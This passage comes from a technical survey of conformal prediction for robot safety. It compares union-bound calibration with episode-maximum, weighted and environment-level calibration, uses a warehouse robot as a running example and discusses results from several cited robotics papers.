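If m = 24, α = 0.01 already meets the target. Using α′ = 4.17×10⁻⁴ would lower the true probability to about 0.2% if m stayed the same, so the union bound would have made the extractor 24 times as strict as necessary. To justify a less strict level, the warehouse would need evidence about m, for instance from a model of how long errors persist.

### When a smaller share costs little

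How much a stricter error rate widens the safety margin depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the errors in the robot's distance estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A margin of 9.8 cm then holds with 95% probability at a single moment. The union bound requires 17.6 cm to keep the same overall probability across 120 moments, and 22.3 cm across all 6,000 control steps, an increase of less than 5 cm.

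Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a system disturbed at every step by noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They then look for a tube around the undisturbed trajectory that contains the entire disturbed trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. With the union bound, the radius at time t is

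r_t = s_t √(a + b log(T/δ)),

where a and b are constants and s_t measures how much noise has accumulated by time t. Dividing the risk among T steps therefore adds only a term that grows like √log T. If the system amplifies small deviations, s_t itself can grow exponentially, and then the logarithm is the least of the designer's worries.

To check safety, Liu and colleagues shrink the safe region by the radius of the tube and verify that the undisturbed trajectory stays inside what remains, which is impossible if the tube is so wide that nothing remains. Because continuous time has infinitely many moments, they also develop a bound that doesn't use the union bound. For systems in which deviations die out, this bound is far too wide over long periods, so they improve it by cutting time into short windows and applying the union bound to the windows. In one example, this replaces a factor of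 about 148 with one of about 3.3.

Dividing the risk among many steps widens the margin only slightly if the shape of the tails is known. Someone who assumes a normal distribution can estimate its standard deviation from a few hundred measurements and calculate the margin for any error rate. Conformal prediction makes no such assumption, so it needs 119,999 calibration cases to support the 22.3 cm margin for 6,000 steps. With fewer cases, it gives no finite margin.

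### When it costs nearly everything

The score distribution does not have a light tail when the extractor omits hazards entirely. Suppose it gives some true constraint zero confidence in 0.2% of images. This does not harm the calibration at α = 0.01. But at α′ = 4.17×10⁻⁴ with 2,399 calibration images, a single such image raises q̂ to its maximum, and the probability that the calibration set contains at least one is over 99%. The calibrated output must then include every possible prohibition, so the robot cannot move.

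The union bound can make uncovered queries as rare as the designer likes, but if the extractor sometimes overlooks things entirely, making them that rare leaves the filter without a feasible action. Avoiding this requires an extractor that overlooks fewer things.

In *CompCPZ*, Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026) build a system that turns instructions into permitted regions for a robot arm, and test several object detectors on simulated tabletop scenes. An off-the-shelf detector missed 29% of objects in small images and 7% in larger ones. No finite margin could cover these misses at error shares below 7%. A detector trained on 800 synthetic images of such scenes missed nothing in 100 new scenes, but 100 scenes cannot establish a miss rate anywhere near the one in 2,400 that the division requires.

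### Giving some steps a larger share

The shares don't have to be equal. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a VLM breaks an instruction such as "near the cup or the plate, but not near the laptop" into clauses, and conformal prediction calibrates a region for each clause with its own error probability δ_i. The region for the whole instruction is then correct with probability at least 1 − Σδ_i, so a designer can choose any shares that add up to the permitted total.

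It makes sense to assign most of the permitted risk to the queries where caution most hinders the robot. Suppose 100 of the example robot's queries take place in wide halls and 20 in a narrow aisle. In the halls, a few false prohibitions cause only a small detour, so the warehouse operator can set the error rate there to 10⁻⁴. This uses 0.01 of the permitted 0.05 and leaves 0.002 for each aisle query, nearly five times the equal share. The higher error rate in the aisle makes the robot less likely to get stuck between the shelves.

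But the halls now need 9,999 calibration queries instead of 2,399. The aisle needs only 499, although these must come from aisles, because an average over the whole building no longer suffices. Giving one query more than 4.17×10⁻⁴ means giving another less, so unequal shares always increase the largest calibration requirement.

The exception is a query that needs no share of the risk. If the robot stands still for two minutes while someone loads it, and no hazard can reach it, an error in any of the 24 queries made during that time is harmless. The other 96 queries can then each have a risk of about 5.2×10⁻⁴, which requires 1,919 calibration queries.

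### Grouping steps into windows

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applies the union bound to windows of n steps for a simulated car. The car forecasts the driving context, such as how dense the traffic is and how aggressively others drive, and conformal prediction gives a set that contains the true context with probability at least 1 − α. For each context in the set, a second model predicts a lower limit on the distance to other vehicles, which fails with probability at most q at each step. A window then contains a failure with probability at most α + nq, and an episode of T steps with probability at most

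⌈T/n⌉ (α + nq).

This bound assumes that the car always finds an acceptable sequence of actions, and it grows in proportion to T. Using windows does not reduce the second term, because ⌈T/n⌉ × nq is at least Tq, the sum over single steps.

The first term is larger than it needs to be. In Tomashevskiy's model, the context stays the same throughout an episode, so a context outside the forecast set is a single failure that affects all windows. Counting it once instead of once per window gives roughly α + Tq and requires no additional data. With T = 1,000, n = 10, α = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁵, the original bound is 1.01, which guarantees nothing, while the corrected one is 0.02.

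In the simulations, the complete system reduced the collision rate from 17.5% to 0.2% in an environment whose context changed frequently between episodes. Without conformal calibration, the rate was 2.0%. This difference suggests that calibration helps, but it doesn't test the bound.

### Checking more often makes the bound worse

Suppose the warehouse buys a faster computer and the robot queries its extractor every second instead of every 5 seconds. An episode now has 600 queries, so each query's error rate can be at most 8.3×10⁻⁵, and the calibration set needs at least 11,999 queries. Yet the robot is, if anything, safer, because it now checks for a hazard about sixteen times while approaching it, instead of at least three.

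Researchers in trajectory planning ran into the same problem earlier with the union bound, which they call *Boole's inequality*. Planners often check a continuous motion at a finite number of moments and add up the collision probabilities. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) cites earlier findings that this makes plans overly cautious and dependent on the time step. As the time step shrinks, the planner may find no acceptable plan.

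Adding up the collision probabilities at each moment overstates the risk because errors at neighbouring moments are nearly the same. If a drone's load is heavier than expected, for example, it stays that way for the whole flight. Checking the flight at twice as many moments doubles the sum but hardly changes the probability of a collision. Lew and colleagues avoid the sum by simulating whole trajectories and limiting the risk at the worst moment of each, so their guarantees do not depend on the time step.

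## Calibrating on the worst moment of each episode

Conformal prediction can similarly avoid adding up risks over time by giving each recorded episode a single score for its worst moment. Jahanshahi and Chen did this with position errors. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) do it in *ENCP* (Episode-Normalized Conformal Prediction) for robots that follow directions in ordinary language, such as "enter the second door". At each step the robot sees a panorama and either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. The robot's *policy*, a neural network, gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of options, and the step is covered if the correct option is in the set.

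### Why pooling the steps of many episodes fails

If the steps of all recorded episodes are pooled into one calibration set, a step from a new episode is not exchangeable with them. Two steps from the same recorded episode share a building, an instruction and a history, so their scores tend to be more alike than either is to the score of a step from a new episode. Swapping the new step with one of the recorded steps would make the new step and a recorded step the similar pair, which changes the joint probability of the three scores. Feliren and colleagues add that episodes differ in length and that each action affects what the robot sees next.

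Suppose glare from a skylight disturbs one in ten of the example robot's tasks. If the warehouse labels 2,280 queries from 2,280 different episodes, about 228 of them come from disturbed tasks. If it labels the same number from only 19 episodes, there is a 14% chance that none of them was disturbed, in which case the calibration data include no queries affected by glare.

Statisticians have the same problem with medical databases that hold several observations per patient. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) recommends repeated subsampling of such data when a coverage guarantee is needed. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) derives a hierarchical form of exchangeability for grouped data. Both approaches guarantee coverage for a single new observation, but a robot needs coverage at every step of a new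 episode.

### One score per episode

The episode-level method differs from the per-query method only in treating each episode as a single case. For each recorded episode, it computes the nonconformity score of the correct option at every step, for example 1 minus that option's probability, and keeps only the largest. It then applies split conformal prediction to these maxima, with δ in place of α, and uses the resulting threshold q̂ at every step of a new episode.

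The proof is short. A new episode is covered at every step exactly when the correct option's score never exceeds q̂, which means that the episode's maximum is at most q̂. If whole episodes are exchangeable, so are their maxima, and the ranking argument for single cases applies to them. Therefore

P(every step is covered) = P(max_t s_t ≤ q̂) ≥ 1 − δ,

where s_t is the score of the correct option at step t.

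The steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way, because each episode is reduced to a single number before the probability argument starts. Episodes can also differ in length, but the scoring rule has to be fixed before calibration.

Feliren and colleagues also divide each score by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the probability of the policy's most probable option. This loosens the threshold when p_max is low. With q̂ = 0.5, an option needs a probability of at least 0.45 if p_max is 0.9, but only 0.2 if p_max is 0.4. The proof works with or without this adjustment. They also tried learning the adjustment with a small neural network, which made the sets slightly larger without consistently improving coverage.

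### Results in familiar and unfamiliar buildings

Feliren and colleagues tested four policies on R2R, a dataset of route instructions in scanned buildings, and two of them on REVERIE, in which the robot has to find a distant object. To check the theorem, they randomly split a pool of episodes into calibration and test sets 300 times. The average share of routes covered at every step was within 0.0017 of the target for all six combinations of policy and dataset at all three error rates. The theorem predicts this because random splitting makes the episodes exchangeable.

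They then calibrated in the buildings used to train the policies and tested in new ones. The table shows the results for a permitted error of 10%, with 1 minus the probability as the score before any adjustment.

| Policy and dataset | Steps covered, pooled | Options per step, pooled | Steps covered, ENCP | Options per step, ENCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, R2R | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| HAMT, R2R | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
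| VLN-BERT (PREVALENT), R2R | 87.3% | 2.7 | 97.2% | 4.5 |
| VLN-BERT (OSCAR), R2R | 88.6% | 3.1 | 97.1% | 4.5 |
| DUET, REVERIE | 87.1% | 5.3 | 97.5% | 8.8 |
| HAMT, REVERIE | 92.9% | 4.3 | 99.0% | 5.3 |

Pooling missed the 90% target in five of the six rows, while ENCP met it in all six. This is weaker evidence about pooling than it seems, because the permitted 10% of misses applies to single steps under pooling and to whole routes under ENCP. ENCP's target is therefore stricter, so it covers more steps but produces larger sets.

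Most of the shortfall under pooling probably comes from the change of building. Feliren and colleagues also tried a score that is zero for the policy's top-ranked option. With a permitted error of 30%, the pooled threshold for DUET on R2R was zero, so the sets contained only that option. It must therefore have been correct in at least 70% of the calibration steps, but in the new buildings it was correct in only about 62%.

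ENCP also did worse when the building changed, missing its own target, the share of routes covered at every step, for every combination except HAMT on REVERIE. This is compatible with the high step coverage in the table, because if routes have six steps, leaving 3.5% of all steps uncovered can affect up to 21% of routes. A warehouse operator who calibrates a robot in one building and sends it to another should therefore not count on the 5%.

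### When correct help preserves the guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of calibrating on the worst step, in a method called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the system adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth. The model then gives each option a confidence score. If the calibrated set contains more than one option, the robot asks a person to choose.

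For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration episode by the lowest confidence that the correct option received at any step. This minimum meets a threshold exactly when the confidence in the correct option meets it at every step, so their robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing what situations it will face later.

Help from a person changes what the robot does next, so the calibration data could be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues avoid this by building calibration sequences in which every step follows correct actions. In a new episode, as long as each prediction set contains the correct option, the robot either executes that option because it is the only one in the set or asks a person, who picks it. The robot therefore stays on the kind of path it was calibrated on until the first step whose set omits the correct option, and an episode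 with such a step counts as a failure whatever happens afterward.

The argument assumes that people always answer correctly. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams of robots with plans of different lengths, and warns that unfaithful help may cause a distribution shift.

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorts toy food according to someone's preferences, only some of which the language model knows. When they allowed a failure rate of 25%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But to reach 76%, it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

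Feliren and colleagues also simulated help. DUET reached its destination in 71.2% of episodes without help, and in 91.1% when the simulator supplied the correct action whenever the set had more than eight options. They state that their coverage result does not certify these assisted routes. Ren and colleagues' argument doesn't apply here, because the calibration data come from routes that the policy chose without help, and the robot still follows its top-ranked option when the set has two to eight options. The example robot has a related problem, because the calibrated constraints affect where it drives, and therefore what it sees next.

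### Keeping one path to the goal

*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on the weakest step of each episode to guarantee that a robot finds an object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar home. A VLM scores each direction the robot could take. The robot discards directions that score below a calibrated threshold, follows the most promising one that remains, and backtracks when it gets stuck.

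Several paths may lead to the object, and the robot needs only one. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the path whose weakest action has the highest score, and calibrate on the score of that action. They prove that the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted failure rate for a whole episode, under these assumptions:

- Some sequence of the proposed actions leads to the goal.
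- The calibration episodes and the new episode are exchangeable.
- The robot eventually tries every action that it has not discarded.
- It carries out its movements reliably.
- It has enough steps.

With probability at least 1 − α, no action on the best path falls below the threshold. In that case, a robot that backtracks completely will find that path, unless it reaches the goal another way first.

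Chen and colleagues calibrated on 500 simulated episodes with α = 0.3. The robot succeeded in 86.0% of 200 test episodes, compared with 81.0% without calibration. This hardly tests the guarantee, since the uncalibrated robot already exceeded the 70% target. Calibration seems to help mainly by saving steps. With a limit of 50 steps instead of 200, the success rate was 73.0% with calibration and 60.3% without. For a physical robot in two apartments, they again calibrated on simulated episodes, and they acknowledge that the guarantee then relies on simulation and real homes being exchangeable.

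The example robot's operators can't choose the most favourable path when they score an episode, because a safety filter needs all the true constraints. That choice works for a search, which succeeds if one good path survives the threshold.

### Weighting the steps before taking the maximum

A plain maximum works badly when some steps are regularly harder than others. For Vu and Nguyen's balancing robot, it would give even the nearest prediction a radius of at least 61 cm instead of 1.7 cm.

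Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, multiply the error R_t at each step by a weight w_t first:

R = max(w_1 R_1, …, w_T R_T).

If C is the conformal quantile of R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error at every step t is at most C/w_t. Distant predictions get smaller weights, and so wider margins, than near ones. Cleaveland and colleagues choose weights that sum to 1 and minimize the quantile. They fit them on separate trajectories, because weights fitted to the calibration data would break its exchangeability with the new trajectory.

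In one test, Cleaveland and colleagues predicted a simulated pedestrian's position at 20 moments over 2.5 seconds, with δ = 0.05. They used 50 trajectories to fit the weights and 596 to calibrate. Over 100 repetitions, their regions contained the whole path in 95.6% of test cases on average, compared with 99.45% for the union bound. The union bound therefore left most of the permitted 5% unused, and its regions were much larger. The gain was smaller for predictions of a fighter jet's altitude. They suspect this is because large errors are rarer there, so dividing the risk among the moments enlarges the regions less.

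*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses a similar construction for robot policies that turn images and language into actions. It bases a band for the whole trajectory on each run's largest deviation from the average successful run, and the band's width can vary over time.

Weighting does not always give a stronger guarantee than the union bound. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train controllers together with a model that predicts the system's future states. They calibrate error margins for the predictions on 1,000 trajectories, using 100 of them to set the weights, and check whether any state within the margins is unsafe. The weighted maximum and the union bound gave nearly the same safety guarantee in most tasks, and the union bound did better in one drone task.

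Ma and colleagues explain that the errors were similar at all steps, so the best weights were nearly equal. This accounts for weighting not improving on a plain maximum, but it doesn't explain why the plain maximum failed to improve on the union bound. The plain maximum and the union bound should give similar margins if errors at different steps are nearly independent, or if the error distribution has such light tails that giving each step a smaller share of the allowed failure probability barely widens the margin.

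The final bound also needs a small correction. It multiplies the share of starting states that pass the check by 1 − α, which assumes that the margins hold with that probability for every starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so α should be subtracted from the share instead. If 98% of starting states pass and α = 0.1, the corrected bound is 88% instead of 88.2%, before allowing for the limited number of states tested.

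### The worst query of a warehouse task

A query's score is 1 minus the lowest confidence the constraint extractor gives any true constraint. This is the smallest threshold at which the output contains every true constraint. The episode's score is the highest of its 120 query scores. If the extractor gives every true constraint a confidence of at least 0.4 throughout a task, except in one image where glare reduces the confidence for the ladder to 0.06, the episode's score is 0.94.

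With δ = 0.05, a finite threshold requires at least 19 episodes, which amount to 2,280 labelled queries and 3 hours and 10 minutes of driving. The union bound needs about as many labels, but each must come from a separate episode, which takes 400 hours of driving. The joint coverage guarantee holds however the queries within an episode depend on one another.

Calibrating on episodes also adapts the threshold to how errors cluster. It allows a per-query error rate of about 1% if uncovered queries come in groups of 24, and about 0.04% if they are independent. The operators don't need to know which is the case.

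If the robot queries every second instead of every five seconds, 19 episodes are still enough, whereas the union bound needs five times as many calibration queries. Neighbouring images are so similar that the highest of 600 scores should be only slightly above the highest of 120. There are more images to label, but if the hazards are stationary, most labels carry over from one image to the next.

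Weights can stop the hardest places from determining the threshold everywhere. Suppose the confidence of true constraints rarely drops below 0.4 in the halls but often drops to 0.05 in a dim aisle. Without weights, the robot would have to keep every constraint with a confidence of at least 0.05, which would add many false prohibitions in the halls. Multiplying hall scores by 1.58 allows a score threshold of about 0.95 in the aisle and 0.6 in the halls, so the robot can ignore hall constraints with a confidence below 0.4. The operators must choose the weight using episodes not used for calibration, and the robot must detect at each query whether it is in a hall or an aisle.

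### Why 19 episodes give an unstable threshold

With 19 episodes, the threshold is the highest score, so one unusual episode can determine it. Koh, Dinesh and colleagues (2026) calibrated on 20 episodes in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability*. Their robot arm looks for an object that may be hidden or absent, and keeps a probability for each explanation of what it has seen. Each episode's score was one minus the lowest probability that the true explanation received. With a permitted error of 10%, the threshold was the second-highest score, 0.937, so the robot could rule out an explanation only if its probability was below 6.3%. The researchers claim no coverage guarantee, because they had inspected the calibration episodes during development.

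The 5% guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 19 episodes that the warehouse might have recorded. The warehouse records only one set and uses the resulting threshold for every later task. If all 19 scores fall below the 95th percentile of episode scores, which has a probability of 0.95^19, or about 38%, the true probability of an uncovered query during a task exceeds 5%.

Ren and colleagues use a stricter error rate so that the promised success rate holds with 99% confidence for the calibration set they actually have. They use 400 calibration examples, which took about 4 hours to label for multi-step tasks. Chen and colleagues make the same correction, which reduces their permitted error from 30% to 25%. The table shows what this means for the example robot, assuming independent episodes without tied scores.

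| Labelled episodes | Driving time | Threshold | Chance that the true risk exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 h 10 min | highest score | 38% | 14% |
| 90 | 15 h | highest score | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 199 | 33 h | tenth-highest score | 46% | 0.4% |
| 199 | 33 h | fourth-highest score | 1% | under 0.1% |

The third row uses the ordinary conformal threshold. The true risk is then above 5% nearly half the time, but seldom far above it.

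Setting the threshold at the highest of 90 scores makes the robot safer, but the threshold still depends on a single episode. If one true constraint in any calibration episode receives zero confidence, the output must include every possible prohibition, as with the union bound. If 1% of episodes contain such a constraint, a calibration set of 19 episodes has a 17% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 90 has a 60% chance. With 199 episodes and the fourth-highest score, the threshold remains usable with up to three such episodes.

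More calibration episodes help only if these complete misses are concentrated in a small fraction of episodes. Suppose they occur in 0.2% of images, as in the earlier example. If they come in groups of 24, they affect 1% of episodes, and the operators can find a usable threshold for δ = 0.05. If they are independent, they affect 21% of episodes, and no amount of calibration data will produce one.

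## Calibrating on whole environments when the robot chooses its own path

Suppose the warehouse operators record 90 episodes, find that the highest score is 0.94, and use that as the threshold. The robot now obeys every constraint with a confidence of at least 0.06, including many that it ignored during the recordings. Some of them block its usual aisle, so it takes another one and sees the ladder from behind instead of from the side. The 90 episodes may contain no such images. Calibration has changed the robot's behaviour, so the new episodes are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, even though the building, the tasks and the lighting are the same.

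A detour doesn't always reduce coverage. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows in a related setting that a change reduces coverage only to the extent that it affects the distribution of states in which the robot errs. The detour is harmless if the extractor recognises the ladder equally well from both sides, but the operators can't find out whether it does from episodes without detours.

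### One score for all positions in a room

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this problem *closed-loop distribution shift* and avoid it with a score that does not depend on the robot's route. Their four-legged robot crosses a room with chairs, and a pretrained detector draws a 3D box around each chair. Each calibration case is a whole room, and its score is the smallest amount by which the boxes must grow to contain every visible chair, from every position the robot could take. If growing the boxes by the conformal quantile of these scores is enough for a new room, it is enough along every route through that room, so the planner can choose its route freely.

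Nobody can check every position, so Dixit and colleagues fix 2,000 sampled positions per room and have the planner use the same ones. With 400 simulated rooms and a permitted error of 15%, the boxes have to grow by 0.75 m on each side, compared with 0.05 m when calibrating on the average over positions. The robot can still get past such large boxes because it treats a spot as occupied only if the boxes from every view so far include it.

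In 30 real rooms, the robot with the large margin stayed safe in 90% of trials. With the averaged calibration, it collided in half of the trials and misclassified some occupied space as free in all of them.

### One threshold for all paths through a map

The example robot also needs to identify each object, because the required distance depends on the object's type. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a simulated wheeled robot. The robot must reach a goal while staying at least 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees. An image model labels what the camera sees, and a mapping algorithm merges the labels into a grid. For each cell j that the robot has observed, the map holds a probability p_t(j, k) that the cell's label is k, and the algorithm updates this probability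 with every new view.

The calibration case is again a whole environment. Its score is the largest labelling error anywhere:

s = max over all paths, times t and observed cells j of [1 − p_t(j, true label of j)].

Let ŝ be the conformal quantile of the calibration scores. In a new environment, each observed cell gets the set of labels

C_t(j) = {k : p_t(j, k) ≥ 1 − ŝ}.

The planner assumes the label in each set that requires the greatest distance, so a cell that could be a tree or a person counts as a person. It then looks for a path to the goal that keeps all these distances. If it finds one, the robot takes one step, updates the map and plans again. If not, the robot explores by moving to places with a better view of the ambiguous cells.

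A small map shows why the score has to include paths the robot did not take during calibration. Two paths lead to the goal, one on the left and one on the right, and three cells matter. For simplicity, the probabilities are constant along each path.

| Cell | True label | Its probability on the left path | Its probability on the right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tree | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 2 | person | 0.90 | 0.15 |
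| 3 | car | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Before calibration, the robot trusts the most probable label in each cell and always goes left. Suppose all calibration environments look like this one and the operators score only the path the robot took. The score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so the prediction sets keep labels with probability at least 0.40.

On the left path, cell 1 has a 0.42 probability of being a person. Its set now includes "person", so the planner requires a distance of 4 m, which closes the left path. The robot goes right, where a tree half hides the person in cell 2, and the map assigns 0.80 to "tree" and 0.15 to "person". The set for cell 2 contains only "tree", so the robot may pass half a metre from the person. This happens in every such environment, although coverage appeared perfect on the left path alone.

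Scoring both paths gives a score of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The sets then keep every label with a probability of at least 0.15, so cell 2 counts as a person and the robot stays 4 m away. If the right path is too narrow for that, the robot has to look for a better view.

### Why the guarantee survives the robot's own choices

The new environment also has a score s, which nobody can compute because the true labels are unknown. If the environments are exchangeable, s is at most ŝ with probability at least 1 − α, by the same ranking argument as for single queries. In that case, every observed cell's set contains the true label at all times and on all paths. The robot follows one of those paths, and it makes no difference that ŝ influenced which one. Since the planner assumes the most demanding label in each set, the distances it keeps are at least the ones that the true labels require. Therefore

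P(task completed safely) ≥ P(s ≤ ŝ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the permitted failure rate for a whole task. The first inequality depends on several assumptions:

- The robot knows its own position, and the objects do not move.
- The sensor sees in all directions, at least as far as the largest required distance, and measures every occupied cell in range.
- Exploration makes the sets small enough after a finite number of attempts.
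- The planner finds a path to the goal whenever one exists.

The last two concern finishing the task. If both paths in the small map stay closed, a robot that can wait stays safe but does not finish its task.

Sundarsingh and colleagues write the probability as conditional on the maps the robot has built, but the ranking argument supports only an average over environments. After the robot has built an unusually confusing map, the probability of an error could be well above α.

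Their planner also uses less information than the guarantee allows, because it uses only each cell's current set. When s ≤ ŝ, the true label is in the cell's set at every time, so the planner could permanently rule out any label that has ever dropped out.

### Results in 61 simulated environments

Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated on 50 environments and tested on 61 others. Each environment had a car, a truck, nine trees and a person who was often near the trees. They compared their planner with one that builds its label sets as if the map's probabilities were correct, and with one that always uses the most probable label.

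| Planner | Target | All labels covered | Task completed safely | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
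| Most probable label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The calibrated sets come close to their targets, and the shortfall at 95% is within the sampling error of about three percentage points. The uncalibrated sets miss theirs by a wide margin, so the map's own probabilities are far too confident. The gap in completed tasks is about 20 points at the two lower targets, but only five points, or about three environments, at 95%.

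More tasks succeeded than had full coverage because a wrong label often doesn't make the task fail. The camera's field of view was only 90 degrees, which violates the sensor assumption, but Sundarsingh and colleagues observed no failures from this.

A score that covers all paths protects against changes in the robot's route, but not against changes in the environment. When the number and positions of the trees varied and the lighting was set to dusk or dawn, coverage fell to 80.3%, below the 90% target, and 93.4% of tasks succeeded.

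Sundarsingh and colleagues also drove a real robot with the thresholds from simulation, at targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. They report only that its path grew from 24.4 m to 25.8 m. The 99% target had no guarantee even in simulation, because it requires at least 99 calibration environments and they had 50.

### What ten paths can stand in for

An environment has infinitely many paths, so Sundarsingh and colleagues computed each score from ten paths between randomly chosen starts and goals. They state that the guarantee holds in theory only if the score includes all paths.

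A weaker guarantee still holds: if ten paths are drawn in the new environment by the same procedure, all ten are covered with probability at least 1 − α. The robot's actual path would have the same guarantee if it were generated the same way, but then one path per calibration environment would have been enough, as with episode-maximum scores. The other nine only add a safety margin for the unusual paths that the calibrated sets cause the robot to take, and no theorem gives the size of that margin.

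Suppose one random path in 20 leads past a spot from which a person looks like a tree. The probability that ten sampled paths all miss that spot is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For 20 paths, it is about 36%. If the calibrated sets block the usual route, as in the small map, the rare path can become the one the robot normally takes.

Sundarsingh and colleagues varied the number of paths at a target of 90%. Coverage was 90.3% with one path, 87.7% with five, 90.2% with ten and 90.0% with 20. Meanwhile, the robot's path grew from 63.7 m to 76.7 m, and the share spent exploring rose from 5.6% to 18.8%. The sets evidently grew, which should have increased coverage if the robot had kept to its old routes. Perhaps the longer routes offset that increase, but with 61 environments and a sampling error of about four percentage points, chance could also explain why coverage did not rise.

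Dixit and colleagues' fixed positions leave a smaller gap, namely the views between those positions. Their approach works because each box depends on a single view. In a merged map, however, a cell's probability depends on all the earlier views, and 2,000 positions allow about 10³³ different sequences of ten views.

### The warehouse from every position

The example robot's extractor answers from a single image, so its operators could calibrate at fixed positions. One calibration case would be one arrangement of the warehouse, with its parked forklifts, ladders and wet patches. If the floor measures 1,000 m² and the robot photographs it from 1,000 positions with a camera that sees in all directions, driving past every position takes a little over an hour. Photographing 19 arrangements, the minimum for δ = 0.05, would take about 21 hours, compared with just over three hours for 19 ordinary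 episodes.

The threshold is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, complete misses occurred in 0.2% of images and affected a tolerable 1% of ordinary episodes. An arrangement with 1,000 positions contains two such images on average, and since the misses come in groups of 24, about 8% of arrangements are affected. That exceeds the permitted 5%, so no usable threshold exists, and the robot could not move because of misses in views it might never have encountered.

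If the robot were restricted to marked lanes with 200 positions along them, about 1.7% of arrangements would be affected, and a usable threshold would exist. The robot would have less freedom to choose its path, but the guarantee would cover every path it could still choose.

### Recording with the filter switched on

The operators could also set the filter's threshold to 0.94, record new episodes with the filter running, and calibrate again. These episodes show where the filtered robot goes, so the operators don't have to consider paths it never takes.

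If the new threshold is 0.97, installing it changes the robot's behaviour again, and the recordings describe a robot with a threshold of 0.94. If the new threshold is 0.90, the operators can keep 0.94, and the new episodes are evidence that 0.94 is strict enough for the behaviour it causes. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 to avoid false prohibitions would change the behaviour again, so the recordings would no longer describe it.

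*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circular dependency for barrier filters with a conformal margin. The safety theorem requires the controller to be fixed before calibration, but the controller must already use the margin that will be computed from its own trajectories.

They construct an example in which ignoring this is disastrous. A system must keep its state x at or above zero. The controller's model assumes that a positive command increases x, but it actually decreases x. During calibration the controller always gives the same negative command, so x rises and every run is safe. The model's errors in these runs are large, so the conformal margin is too. To maintain that margin, the filter replaces the negative command with a strong positive one, which drives x below zero from almost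 every starting state. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but there was no warning in the calibration data, where every run was safe.

Reweighting the old episodes to resemble the new behaviour would avoid recording more. This requires the ratio of each episode's probability under the new behaviour to its probability under the old, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, such as camera images.

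### Recalibrating after each change

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the recording and calibration until the thresholds hardly change. Their simulated vehicles predict and react to one another's movements. Calibrating only once made the predicted regions too large with two vehicles and too small with three. With two vehicles, 0.3% of positions fell outside the regions when 15% were permitted, and the vehicle drove so cautiously that it sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, 40.4% fell outside when 10% were permitted, and four rounds of recalibration reduced this to 11.0%.

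Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if any change in the thresholds leads to a smaller change in the next round. The guarantee applies only once the process has converged. With three vehicles, the regions began to change again when they continued past the fourth round, so a pause in the changes does not prove convergence.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, obtain a guarantee for every round by adding an allowance for the next change in behaviour. Let r_old be the current margin and q the conformal quantile from episodes recorded with it. The new margin is the smallest r that satisfies

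r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|,

where κ limits how much the score can rise per unit of change in the margin. If r_old is 2 m, q is 1 m and κ is 0.3, the new margin is 1.23 m instead of 1 m. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who avoids it, recalibrating without the allowance reduced coverage to nearly zero in the early rounds, while the method with the allowance kept to its 90% target.

The guarantee requires a safe initial margin and a valid κ. Convergence is proved only for κ below 1/3. In a test with drones, κ was 0.6, but the margin still settled at about 1 m. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar limits on the change in scores for teams of robots.

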